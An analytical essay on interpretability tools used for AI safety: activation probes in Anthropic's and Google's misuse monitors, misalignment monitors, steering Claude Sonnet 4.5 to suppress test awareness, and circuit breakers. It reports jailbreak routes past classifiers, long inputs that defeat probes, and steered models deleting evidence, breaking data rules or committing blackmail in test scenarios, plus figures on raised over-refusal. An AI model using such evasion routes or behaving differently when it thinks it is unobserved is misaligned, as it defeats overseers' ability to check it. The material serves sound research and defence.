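*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. The link from the entity recognition paper to these probes fails the rule for indirect lineage, even though the later paper cites the earlier one and Obeso, Ferrando and Nanda worked on both. The team trained the probes on answers that Claude had checked against web searches, did not use the SAE features, and said it had built on another group's method of checking an answer entity by entity. Accepting the link would not raise the level, because Obeso and colleagues considered their probes too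 unreliable for production. In long answers, the best version caught about 70 per cent of the invented entities while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the real ones.

Whether the entity recognition features beat a fair baseline remains open. Ferrando and colleagues compared them with ten random features, which is good evidence that the effect is specific to the features they found. A fairer baseline would be a prompt telling the model to admit when it doesn't know something. The work has a stronger case as a way of making discoveries, and the supervisors thought it mattered more as evidence that SAEs can find unexpected things than for what it revealed about hallucination.

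### Practice case: concept ablation during fine-tuning

The second project produced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a trained model to a new purpose, but the model can learn something unintended from it. Suppose the right answer to every multiple-choice question in a dataset is also the longest. A model could learn the subject or learn to pick the longest answer, and nothing in the data would favour learning the subject. Developers could add questions with short right answers, but sometimes such flaws in the data can't be fixed. For example, a very capable model might detect hints that it is in training, and developers may be unable to remove them all.

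According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang began with a fixed task. Every training example would contain a misleading cue, and they had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. Several of their ideas failed, and they switched datasets along the way, but they kept the task. The method that worked removes the directions for an unwanted concept from the model's activations during fine-tuning. For a single direction v of length 1, this means

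h → h − (h·v)v,

which leaves the activation with no component along v. The model then can't rely on that concept to get the training answers right and has to learn something else. One use was to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general.

CAFT's origin is classified as goal-directed based on the supervisors' later account. If that account conflicts with the paper that introduced CAFT, the paper's wording should take precedence. The essay supports level 1, with a direct lineage, because the researchers tested their own method in experiments.

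It is again unclear whether CAFT beats the baseline, partly because the task forbids any change to the data, which rules out the strongest and easiest alternative. CAFT would help only a company that can't repair its data, and the supervisors acknowledge elsewhere in the essay that improving the data is often enough.

Both practice cases reach level 1, so they give no reason to prefer one kind of research to the other. Even if their levels had differed, they would be weak evidence, because the supervisors picked them from projects that had worked.

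### How the tracing can go wrong

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives two accounts of how Anthropic came to steer Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it stop treating audits as tests. In one passage, the work is an example of focused research, which starts from the need to evaluate future models and chooses a task to fit that need. According to a later passage about the approach of Jack Lindsey, whose team did the steering, the work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The first account is probably a reconstruction of why the work was valuable, and the second sounds more like how it happened. An auditor who had read only the first would have recorded the work as a success for goal-directed research.

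Relying on papers from the time only partly protects against misjudging why a study was done. Researchers who want money or attention from people worried about AI safety have a reason to name a safety problem in the introduction, whatever first interested them. This would make goal-directed research look more common than it is.

AI companies also report on their own tools, and outsiders often can't check the results. In 2024 Anthropic announced probes that detected sleeper agents with an AUROC above 99 per cent. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so this is close to perfect. But Anthropic had deliberately trained those models to misbehave, so the result can't establish how well the probes would work on a model that developed such behaviour by itself.

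A company's statement that it used a tool is enough to count as a use in this audit, because often nobody else can know. But the company's praise for the tool doesn't settle the baseline question without a published comparison. These rules are still biased towards companies that publish a lot, since a secretive company could use just as many findings and get no credit for them.

Credit is harder to assign fairly when a finding is several steps removed from a use. Turner and colleagues place activation addition in a line of work that includes arithmetic on word vectors in 2013 and a direction for smiles in generated images in 2016. Unlimited indirect credit would count the word-vector finding toward every steering tool, while crediting only the last step would leave out the discoveries that made it possible. The audit therefore gives indirect credit only where researchers acknowledged each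 link, and keeps it separate from direct credit. More generous rules would mostly help the older exploratory findings, which have had the most time to lead to later work. Readers who distrust indirect credit can remove it and see whether the comparison between origins changes.

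## Monitors that read a model's activations

In 2016, Alain and Bengio built probes to learn what the layers of an image classifier do. Ten years later, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use probes on their language models' activations to detect people who want help with weapons or cyberattacks, and to detect misbehavior by the models. The formula for a probe is nearly the same. Most of the later work went into choosing what to detect and making false alarms rare enough that people can act on the alerts.

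### From understanding layers to detecting lies

Each layer of a network works only with what the layer below passes up, so a later layer can't contain more information about an image than an earlier one. Yet Alain and Bengio found that their probes did better on later layers. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, a probe on the input was wrong 99 per cent of the time, and a probe near the top was wrong 31 per cent of the time. They concluded that the network gradually rearranges information into a form that a simple classifier can use. Similarly, a person can recognise a lion in a photograph but not in a printout of the file's raw bytes.

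They also pointed out that a probe can predict properties other than the categories the network learned. Researchers can supply labels for any property and test whether a layer contains information about it. Safety researchers later chose properties such as truth, deception and danger.

Burns, Ye and colleagues wanted a probe for truth that would work even where people can't supply correct labels. Their method turns a yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". The probe gives them scores p₊ and p₋, and training makes this sum as small as possible:

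(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 also add up to 1 but don't distinguish the statement from its negation, so the second term adds a penalty of 0.25 for them. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 get a total penalty of only 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was about 4 per cent more accurate on average than asking the model directly. Its weakness is that neither term measures truth, so any property that belongs to exactly one of the two statements would satisfy the formula, such as being the one that a person mentioned in the prompt would agree with.

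In 2024, Anthropic built probes to detect sleeper agents, which are models that behave well until a trigger appears in the input. One of its test models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Researchers had already found that ordinary safety training could leave such behaviour in place. Anthropic's team asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, recorded the activations for the answers "yes" and "no", and used the difference as the probe's direction. The question and answers included no example of the trigger or the bad code, but the probe still separated good behaviour from bad almost perfectly.

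Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried less artificial cases. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using instructions to be honest or dishonest about simple facts, and tested them on situations where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. When the threshold was set to give false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary chat, the probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses, but that false-alarm rate would still be a serious problem in a busy product.

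McKenzie and colleagues studied whether it would be practical for a company to check every conversation for high stakes. They trained probes on conversations written by a language model and tested them on realistic ones from other sources. The best probe needed only about a millionth of the compute a language model uses, so they suggested using a probe as a first filter, followed by a classifier that needs more compute.

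### Why one stage is not enough

A probe reads activations that the chatbot computes anyway, so the only extra computation is multiplying each number in an activation by a weight and adding up the results. For an activation of 8,192 numbers, this takes about 2 × 8,192, or 16,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 8 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts, needs about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion per token, which is about a million times as many.

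Probes that read every layer need more computation, but the increase is negligible. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token on a 27-billion-parameter model from Google. Even a small classifier with 4 billion parameters would need 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

A cheap detector can still be useless if what it looks for is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and that a probe catches 90 per cent of those and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the rest. It flags

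- 0.9 × 100 = 90 harmful conversations
- 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000 harmless ones.

Only 90 of the 10,090 flags, or about 0.9 per cent, are correct. A company that refused every flagged request would refuse more than a hundred harmless requests for each harmful one.

Suppose a slower and better classifier rechecks the flagged conversations, keeping 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 harmful and 100 harmless conversations, so about 45 per cent of the remaining flags are correct, and the slower classifier has to run on only one conversation in a thousand. This assumes that the classifier is no more likely to flag the harmless conversations that the probe flagged than other harmless ones. If both detectors make the same mistakes, the second stage helps much less.

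### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic's first system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), screened users' messages with one classifier and the chatbot's answers with another, without using probes. It defended against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, and focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

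Attackers found two ways past the first system. Some scattered a forbidden question through a block of computer code and told the chatbot to reassemble it, so the input looked harmless. Others had the chatbot answer in code words, for example by calling chemical reagents food flavourings, so the answer looked harmless to a classifier that read it without the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a classifier that reads the question and answer together. It roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses but cost 50 per cent more to run than the first system.

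The final version has a linear probe that scores every exchange while the chatbot is still writing. When the score passes a threshold, a language model also scores the exchange. This second classifier is a modified version of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then combines the two raw scores, the values before the sigmoid turns them into probabilities:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

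Training the probe was awkward because each label applied to a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge every token as it appears. Imagine two conversations that open with the same harmless chemistry question, one of which later turns to nerve gas. The shared opening counts as harmful in one and harmless in the other, so ordinary training would push its score towards 0.5. The team first averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token couldn't cause an alarm. It then weighted each position's contribution to the training loss by

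wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ),

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score at token t and the sum covers all the positions. If there were just two positions with scores of −3 and 2, their weights would be about 0.7 and 99.3 per cent. The harmless opening then hardly affects the loss, and a confident alarm in a harmless conversation incurs a heavy penalty.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe let about 1.4 per cent of attacks succeed. It did better than the smaller of two language-model classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers, because the probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's were. The larger classifier, used as the second stage, could therefore correct the probe's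 mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the whole system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means that the system scores real conversations without interfering in them. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the computation that the single classifier had needed to read all the traffic. Sending that classifier only 5.5 per cent of traffic would reduce computation about 18-fold, and a newer classifier that needed a third as much computation accounts for most of the remaining reduction.

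The improvement in refusals is smaller than the team's comparison makes it look. The team compares its refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent that Sharma and colleagues had reported, but its own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent. A two-stage system with language models at both stages and no probe refused even less, 0.036 per cent. The probe mainly reduced the computation needed. All these refusal rates include correct refusals, so the final system's rate of false refusals was at most 0.05 per cent.

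The evidence on security is encouraging but thin. Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. They made about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one attack that worked on more than five questions. None worked on all eight. Testers of the original design had found 13 serious attacks in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. If the new system were only as secure as the two-stage system without a probe, the new result would occur by chance about half the time. Adding the probe doesn't seem to have weakened the defence, but it may not have strengthened it either.

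### How long inputs defeated Google's probes

Google DeepMind's probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues chose this area partly because it is hard, since defenders of computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. The probes are applied only to the user's messages and use activations from a single middle layer of the model.

The team trained its probes on short prompts, but Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens. The standard linear probe averages its score over all tokens, and it missed 99 per cent of harmful requests placed before, after or between long stretches of ordinary code. If 50 harmful tokens score 10 each and the other 999,950 score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for an input with nothing harmful in it.

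An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88 per cent. Using the highest score anywhere in the input missed nothing but flagged 44 per cent of harmless long inputs. Long inputs have so many tokens that a stray high score is likely. If one token in a million had such a score at random, an input of 1,000 tokens would set off a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens 59 per cent of the time.

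Kramár and colleagues settled on a compromise between the average and the maximum. Their selected probe slides a window of ten tokens along the input, takes a weighted average inside the window at each position t,

v̄ₜ = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ,

and uses the highest of these averages as its score. Here vⱼ is the score of token j, αⱼ is its learned weight, and both sums run over the ten tokens that end at t. A short request can now trigger an alarm wherever it appears, while a single odd token usually can't.

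| Detector | Attacks missed in long inputs | False alarms on harmless long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest scores only | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the input | 6.1% | 0.7% |

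Training on long inputs worked slightly better than changing the design, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The team also tried an automated search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the probe's code and the system kept the versions that performed best. After about 2,500 attempts, the search had found designs that, like the team's own, use the highest scores instead of an average.

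The selected probe also missed 26 per cent of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14 per cent. When another model rewrote harmful requests as parts of stories, the probe missed 42 per cent and Flash missed 21 per cent. The probe did better than Flash on published jailbreaks, missing 2.4 per cent compared with 8.7 per cent. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

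Google's team also tested a two-stage system. Anthropic's probe sends everything above its threshold to the classifier, whereas Google's sends only uncertain cases with intermediate scores and classifies the rest itself. Sending about 8 per cent of inputs to Flash gave fewer errors than using either detector alone, although the error bars overlapped. The team reports that its findings informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini, but this does not establish whether those probes use the ten-token window.

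### Watching for a model's own misbehaviour

Anthropic's and Google's systems both try to catch people misusing a model. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, points out that neither deals with misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developers' wishes. Further training might also teach a misaligned model to evade the probe.

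OpenAI has since added probes to its defences against misalignment. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the system that monitors the company's internal use of its models. The higher layers are a model that reviews activity, an investigating agent, automated investigation and finally people. According to *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, another LessWrong post, the probes check every token a model produces and escalate anything worrying. As in Anthropic's system, the detector that needs the least compute checks the most material.

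Researchers are interested in activations partly because written reasoning may become less informative. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported on how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Both abilities tend to make a model harder to monitor by reading its reasoning, and OpenAI's researchers expect the problem to grow as models become more intelligent. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying that it is investigating activation-based alternatives after its GPT-6 Astra model proved harder to monitor through its written reasoning. Lindsey, at Anthropic, cites the same concern as a reason to improve and deploy activation monitors.

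Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has built probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents the probes as efficient enough to run in real time. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but reward hacking is more relevant to concerns about misalignment than weapons requests are.

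All these probes require someone to decide in advance what to detect. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid this by translating activations into text, but the text sometimes contains invented details, and producing it takes a lot of compute. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, from the same LessWrong series, notes that an NLA needs hundreds of tokens to describe one activation. An 8-billion-parameter model would use about 5 trillion operations to write a 300-token description, some 300 million times as many as a probe uses. For now, such tools make more sense for examining selected activations than for reading every token.

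### Classifying the four findings

| Finding | Origin | Highest level | Lineage | Compared with a simpler or standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on hidden layers (2016) | Exploratory | 3 | Direct | Close to a language-model classifier on recorded attacks, at negligible cost |
| Label-free truth probes (2022) | Goal-directed | 1 | Direct | About 4 per cent more accurate than asking the model |
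| Probes for deception and sleeper agents (2024–25) | Goal-directed | 1 | Direct | Open |
| Probes for high-stakes conversations (2025) | Goal-directed | 3 | Indirect | Less accurate than the best language model, far cheaper |

The rating for the 2016 probes is based mainly on Constitutional Classifiers++. Its first stage is a linear classifier on a model's activations, as in Alain and Bengio's work, but it reads all the layers together instead of one at a time. Cunningham and colleagues say the system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reader who doesn't count a shadow deployment as continuous use could base the rating on Gemini instead. The lineage would then be indirect, because the probes that Kramár and colleagues recommend add several steps to the linear probe, but the level would stay at 3.

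The high-stakes probes are linked to the live system by a longer chain. Kramár and colleagues say that they combined the sliding window from McKenzie and colleagues with an attention probe, and that their findings informed the live system. Both links meet the audit's requirement for a statement by the later researchers. A reader who wants proof that the product uses the window itself would lower this finding to level 1.

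Neither of the other two findings has a documented link to a working product. Cunningham and colleagues cite Burns, Ye and colleagues among earlier work on linear probes but trained their own probe on labelled exchanges, and a citation alone doesn't count as a link. OpenAI's probes have a similar purpose to the deception and sleeper-agent probes. If OpenAI said it had built on either, the finding would rank higher.

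A newer method could change how probes compare with simpler methods. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to judge whether the conversation is harmful. Like a probe, this takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. It needs to write only a few more tokens. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. Zhang and colleagues say the method has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

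Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they aren't directly comparable with the probe results. A probe still uses less compute, and it can stop a dangerous answer halfway through, whereas self-assessment begins after the answer is finished. But self-assessment gives a reason for each flag and should improve as the model does. Anthropic uses it as an additional layer of defence.

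### How much probes owe to interpretability

A sceptic could object that the field's best example of a useful finding is ordinary machine learning. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the baseline for activation monitors as a logistic regression classifier trained on one layer's activations. Statisticians had used logistic regression for decades before anyone applied it to a chatbot. Alain and Bengio themselves discuss a 2011 study that fitted classifiers to the layers of a network, and other researchers were already reusing the later layers of image networks for new tasks. Engineers who wanted a classifier that needed little compute could well have thought of training one on activations without any interest in how networks work.

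The deployed systems support much of this objection. The biggest improvements came from a better training loss, better ways of combining scores, and the addition of a second stage. Kramár and colleagues trace the two-stage design to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images. None of these improvements required understanding how Claude or Gemini represents a nerve agent. Researchers also tried building probes from sparse autoencoder features, which is closer to the field's ambitions, but plain probes generally did better.

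Still, interpretability did contribute to these monitors. Alain and Bengio showed that simple classifiers could measure what each layer makes accessible, and later researchers extended this to properties such as truth and deception, which nobody had trained the models to report. Some of the people who built the monitors also came from the field. Five of the researchers behind the Gemini probes, including Kramár and Nanda, also wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They knew how to extract activations and where probes tend to fail, which probably saved Google a good deal of time.

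The 2016 finding keeps its direct link and its level 3 because, under the rules, the rating depends on whether a tool uses the finding, not on whether someone else would have discovered it. The finding is weaker evidence that understanding networks makes them safer. Alain and Bengio developed probes out of curiosity, to explain a network's layers, but companies adopted them to take measurements and didn't need that explanation.

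## Steering a model by changing its activations

Steering changes a model's activations, whereas probes only read them. Its best-known safety use came in 2025, when Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less able to recognise tests and found that the model then misbehaved more often. The method grew out of earlier work on word analogies and on a neural network trained to find cheese in a maze.

### From word arithmetic to steering vectors

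In 2013, researchers showed that they could solve some analogies by doing arithmetic on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The difference between two vectors can therefore represent a concept, and adding that difference to another vector can move it towards the concept.

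In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to a small network that chooses moves in a maze. Other researchers had trained it to find cheese, and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues wanted to understand its goals. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

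The team found 11 channels about halfway through the network that tracked the cheese's location. Each channel was a grid of 256 activations. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the network towards a place the researchers chose. This gave them only partial control, and moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network probably had other ways of tracking it.

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the forum post that first described this work, also introduced a "cheese vector", which is the activations for a maze with cheese minus the activations for the same maze without it. When the researchers subtracted this vector, the network usually ignored the cheese and headed for the corner. They conjectured that equally simple arithmetic could change alignment-relevant properties of other models.

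Three members of the maze team then helped develop activation addition, which steers a language model by adding a vector to its activations. The vector is the difference h₊ − h₋ between the model's activations for two contrasting prompts. In the revised version of the paper that introduced the method, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) choose the layer, the position in the text where they add the vector, and a multiplier for its strength, usually below 15. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer, GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, brought up weddings more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent without steering.

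Even in these early tests, steering made text less natural. On OPT, an older model from Meta, it reduced the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised a measure of how unnatural the text was from 8.9 to 13.8. On Llama 3, both changes were much smaller. Steering did far better than prompting on OPT, where asking for less toxic text raised the toxicity score to 0.200. But OPT was not trained to follow instructions, so prompting it is a weak baseline by later standards.

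A single pair of prompts can also be misleading. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but they are also different words with different associations, and the vector includes all of that. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, average the difference over N pairs,

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (h₊ᵢ − h₋ᵢ),

so that accidental differences tend to cancel out and the one that all the pairs share remains.

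Representation engineering, which appeared a few months after activation addition, is more systematic. Zou and colleagues wrote tasks meant to bring out a concept, such as asking the model how much of some quality a passage contains. For a behaviour such as honesty, they gave one instruction that called for it and another that didn't. They then collected the model's activations and fitted a direction to the differences. When they used such directions to make models more honest, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, rose by 18.1 percentage points over simply asking. They also trained models to make the desired activations permanent, which led to circuit breakers the following year.

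### How Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it on honeypots, which are invented situations where the model could do something wrong and apparently get away with it. In one, the model works for a company and has been passing the company's techniques to students. It learns that a compliance scan is coming and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record.

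Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of 100 honeypots, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 per cent. But more than 80 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.5's output also mentioned that the situation looked like a test. Its perfect score might have shown only that it behaved well when it detected signs of a test.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model, compares an early version of the model with the final one, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the model's middle layer. Some of the features whose activation had increased most on the honeypots represented fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. This suggested that training had made the model more alert to artificial situations, whether or not it mentioned them.

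The team then assembled 14 vectors that might represent this alertness. Ten were SAE features, and four came from contrasting prompts, as in activation addition. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The team subtracted one vector at a time from the activations at every token and adjusted the strength by trial and error to get the largest effect without making the output nonsense.

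All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8 to 9 per cent of honeypots. For most of the vectors, the rate of misbehaviour was between 0 and 5 per cent. The team repeated the experiment on two other sets of tests.

| Test | Mentioned a test, without steering | Misbehaved, without steering | Misbehaved, with steering | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved |
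|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The vectors had similar effects in longer audits, in which another AI model invented a situation and played it out over many turns. In one, the steered model trained a system on user data marked "do not use" while acknowledging that this broke the rules. In most of the misbehaviour, the model went along with harmful instructions or tempting situations but didn't pursue harmful goals of its own.

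*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concludes that the original tests measured the model's awareness of tests instead of its alignment. Anthropic's milder conclusion fits the data better. Steering had no effect on the financial-crimes test, and on research sabotage even the steered model did far better than Sonnet 4, so some of the improvement was probably real. The honeypot results alone can't establish this, because eight cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 15 per cent, which includes Sonnet 4's 11 per cent.

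### Did the vector cause the misbehaviour?

Any sufficiently strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so the team also tried subtracting ten random SAE features of the same size as the chosen ones. The model mentioned tests slightly less often but never misbehaved, which is good evidence that the effect depends on which vector is subtracted.

A more serious worry is that the vectors mix awareness of tests with something else. Suppose that a vector is the average of two directions,

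v = ½(v_test + v_ethics).

Subtracting v would then make the model less alert to tests and less ethical. An auditor would see a model that stops mentioning tests and starts deleting evidence, and might wrongly conclude that it had been hiding its true character. Anthropic couldn't rule this out but thought it unlikely, because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad conduct and the SAE features don't appear to represent ethics.

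Anthropic's later *Circuits Updates* (2026) weakens the second half of that defence, reporting that features can look alike and still have different effects. One feature for "green" changed a model's answer about the colour of grass, while a near-identical one affected only the colour codes that programmers use. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 groups of three to five features and asked it to pick the one in each group that would steer the model. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.446 using the usual feature descriptions. It improved to 0.355 when it could also see which later features each one influenced.

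The same researchers made Claude Haiku 4.5 commit blackmail in a test scenario by adding a feature for desperation. Haiku normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Adding a feature unrelated to recognising tests can therefore cause misbehaviour, and this effect may not be predictable from the feature's description.

Anthropic also looked for evidence that didn't depend on steering. It sampled ten responses to each honeypot from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the strength of the suspicion and fiction features predicted slightly better than chance whether the model would behave well. This supports the idea that unspoken suspicion affects behaviour, but a feature that mixed suspicion with ethics would also predict good behaviour.

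A cleaner check would use a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, describes a parallel project that trained models to act differently during evaluations. With such a model, researchers can compare its behaviour under steering with its behaviour in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) has since studied the same kind of direction in six models that anyone can download, contrasting prompts about "a real user" with prompts about "an AI evaluator". Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) offer another way to detect a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, by putting that suspicion into words.

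Sonnet 4.5 probably earned its perfect score partly because it recognised that it was being tested. The 8 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the scenarios were still artificial, the steering strength was tuned for effect and the figure comes from the most effective of 14 vectors.

### Two claims to the same success

Supporters of task-driven research have good reason to cite this case. Anthropic's specific problem was an evaluation that no longer worked, and a simple tool helped. Nanda concluded that the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts had worked here, where the field's ambition of near-complete understanding had been useless.

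But the project began out of curiosity, according to one of the two accounts in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda co-wrote. The essay explains why optimising for a fixed target would have worked poorly. If the team had tried to maximise misbehaviour, it would have learned how to make the model misbehave rather than how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppressing talk of tests was a safer target, but many vectors did this without changing the model's behaviour, so the researchers had to keep exploring to understand the difference.

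The essay's claim that a simple vector beat the SAE features is also less certain than it sounds. Anthropic scaled the SAE features to a common size but multiplied the prompt vectors by a fixed number, which left them at different sizes. A larger vector changes the activations more, so the experiment didn't compare the two methods fairly. In the longer audits, one vector of each kind stood out because it increased several kinds of bad behaviour. The SAE had also provided the early evidence that training was making the model more suspicious.

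Both sides therefore have a point. The team did useful work without understanding the whole model, as Nanda argues, but it found the result by pursuing a question without knowing how to score the answer.

### Circuit breakers and the Cygnet model

Circuit breakers were designed from the start to stop jailbreaks without having to anticipate each one. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) retrain a model so that its activations are redirected when it starts to write something harmful. The training targets this stage because an attacker can disguise a request in countless ways, but the model still has to produce the harmful answer. Despite the name, the method doesn't involve finding a circuit.

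If h is the original model's activation and h′ is the retrained model's activation for the same text, the training loss is

L = c_s max(0, cos(h, h′)) + c_r ‖h − h′‖.

The first term applies to harmful text and depends on the cosine between the original and new activations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if a harmful passage originally produced (2, 1, 1) and now produces (1, −1, −1), the cosine and the first term are both zero, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. The second term penalises any change to the activations on harmless text. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both. RMU, an unlearning method, is similar but pushes activations towards a random direction.

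| | Llama 3 8B, original | With circuit breakers | Mistral 7B, original | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, average over nine attacks and no attack | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |
| Conversation score (MT-Bench) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
| Refusals in a test of over-refusal | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 3.4% |

Capability fell by less than 1 per cent. By comparison, a Mistral model that other researchers had trained against one particular attack scored only 6.00 for conversation and still answered 31.7 per cent of harmful requests. The rise in refusals is a more noticeable drawback. Llama refused almost three times as often in ordinary conversations, which would annoy users of a popular chatbot.

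The team also tried leaving the model unchanged and using a probe to stop harmful answers, which takes less computation. The original Llama model answered 32.6 per cent of harmful requests. With thresholds set to give about the same number of unnecessary refusals, it answered 9.0 per cent with a linear probe, 6.8 per cent with a small neural network as the probe, and 3.1 per cent with circuit breakers. Most of the benefit was therefore available without retraining, although the attackers did not know about the probes and did not try to evade them.

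In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) defeated the defence every time by making a few simple changes to one of the original attacks. This attack alters the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, so the attacker needs a copy of the model. This is a serious weakness for open models, but we can conclude less from it about a chatbot that people can reach only through a website.

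Gray Swan, a company where several of the inventors of circuit breakers worked, used the method in a product called Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that also included other techniques from representation engineering. In Zou and colleagues' tests, Cygnet answered 0.8 per cent of harmful requests and scored higher for conversation than the original model. Gray Swan's *Systems online* announced Cygnet as the company's second product but also called it an illustration of a model built for maximum safety, which sounds more like a demonstration than a service with many users. By 2026, Gray Swan was advertising Cygnal, which classifies and blocks dangerous inputs and outputs while a system is running.

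### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

Researchers working with Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025. These are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to invent facts. A language model writes contrasting instructions from a description of the trait, and the vector is the difference between the studied model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. The researchers' aim from the start was to detect and control unwanted changes in a model's character.

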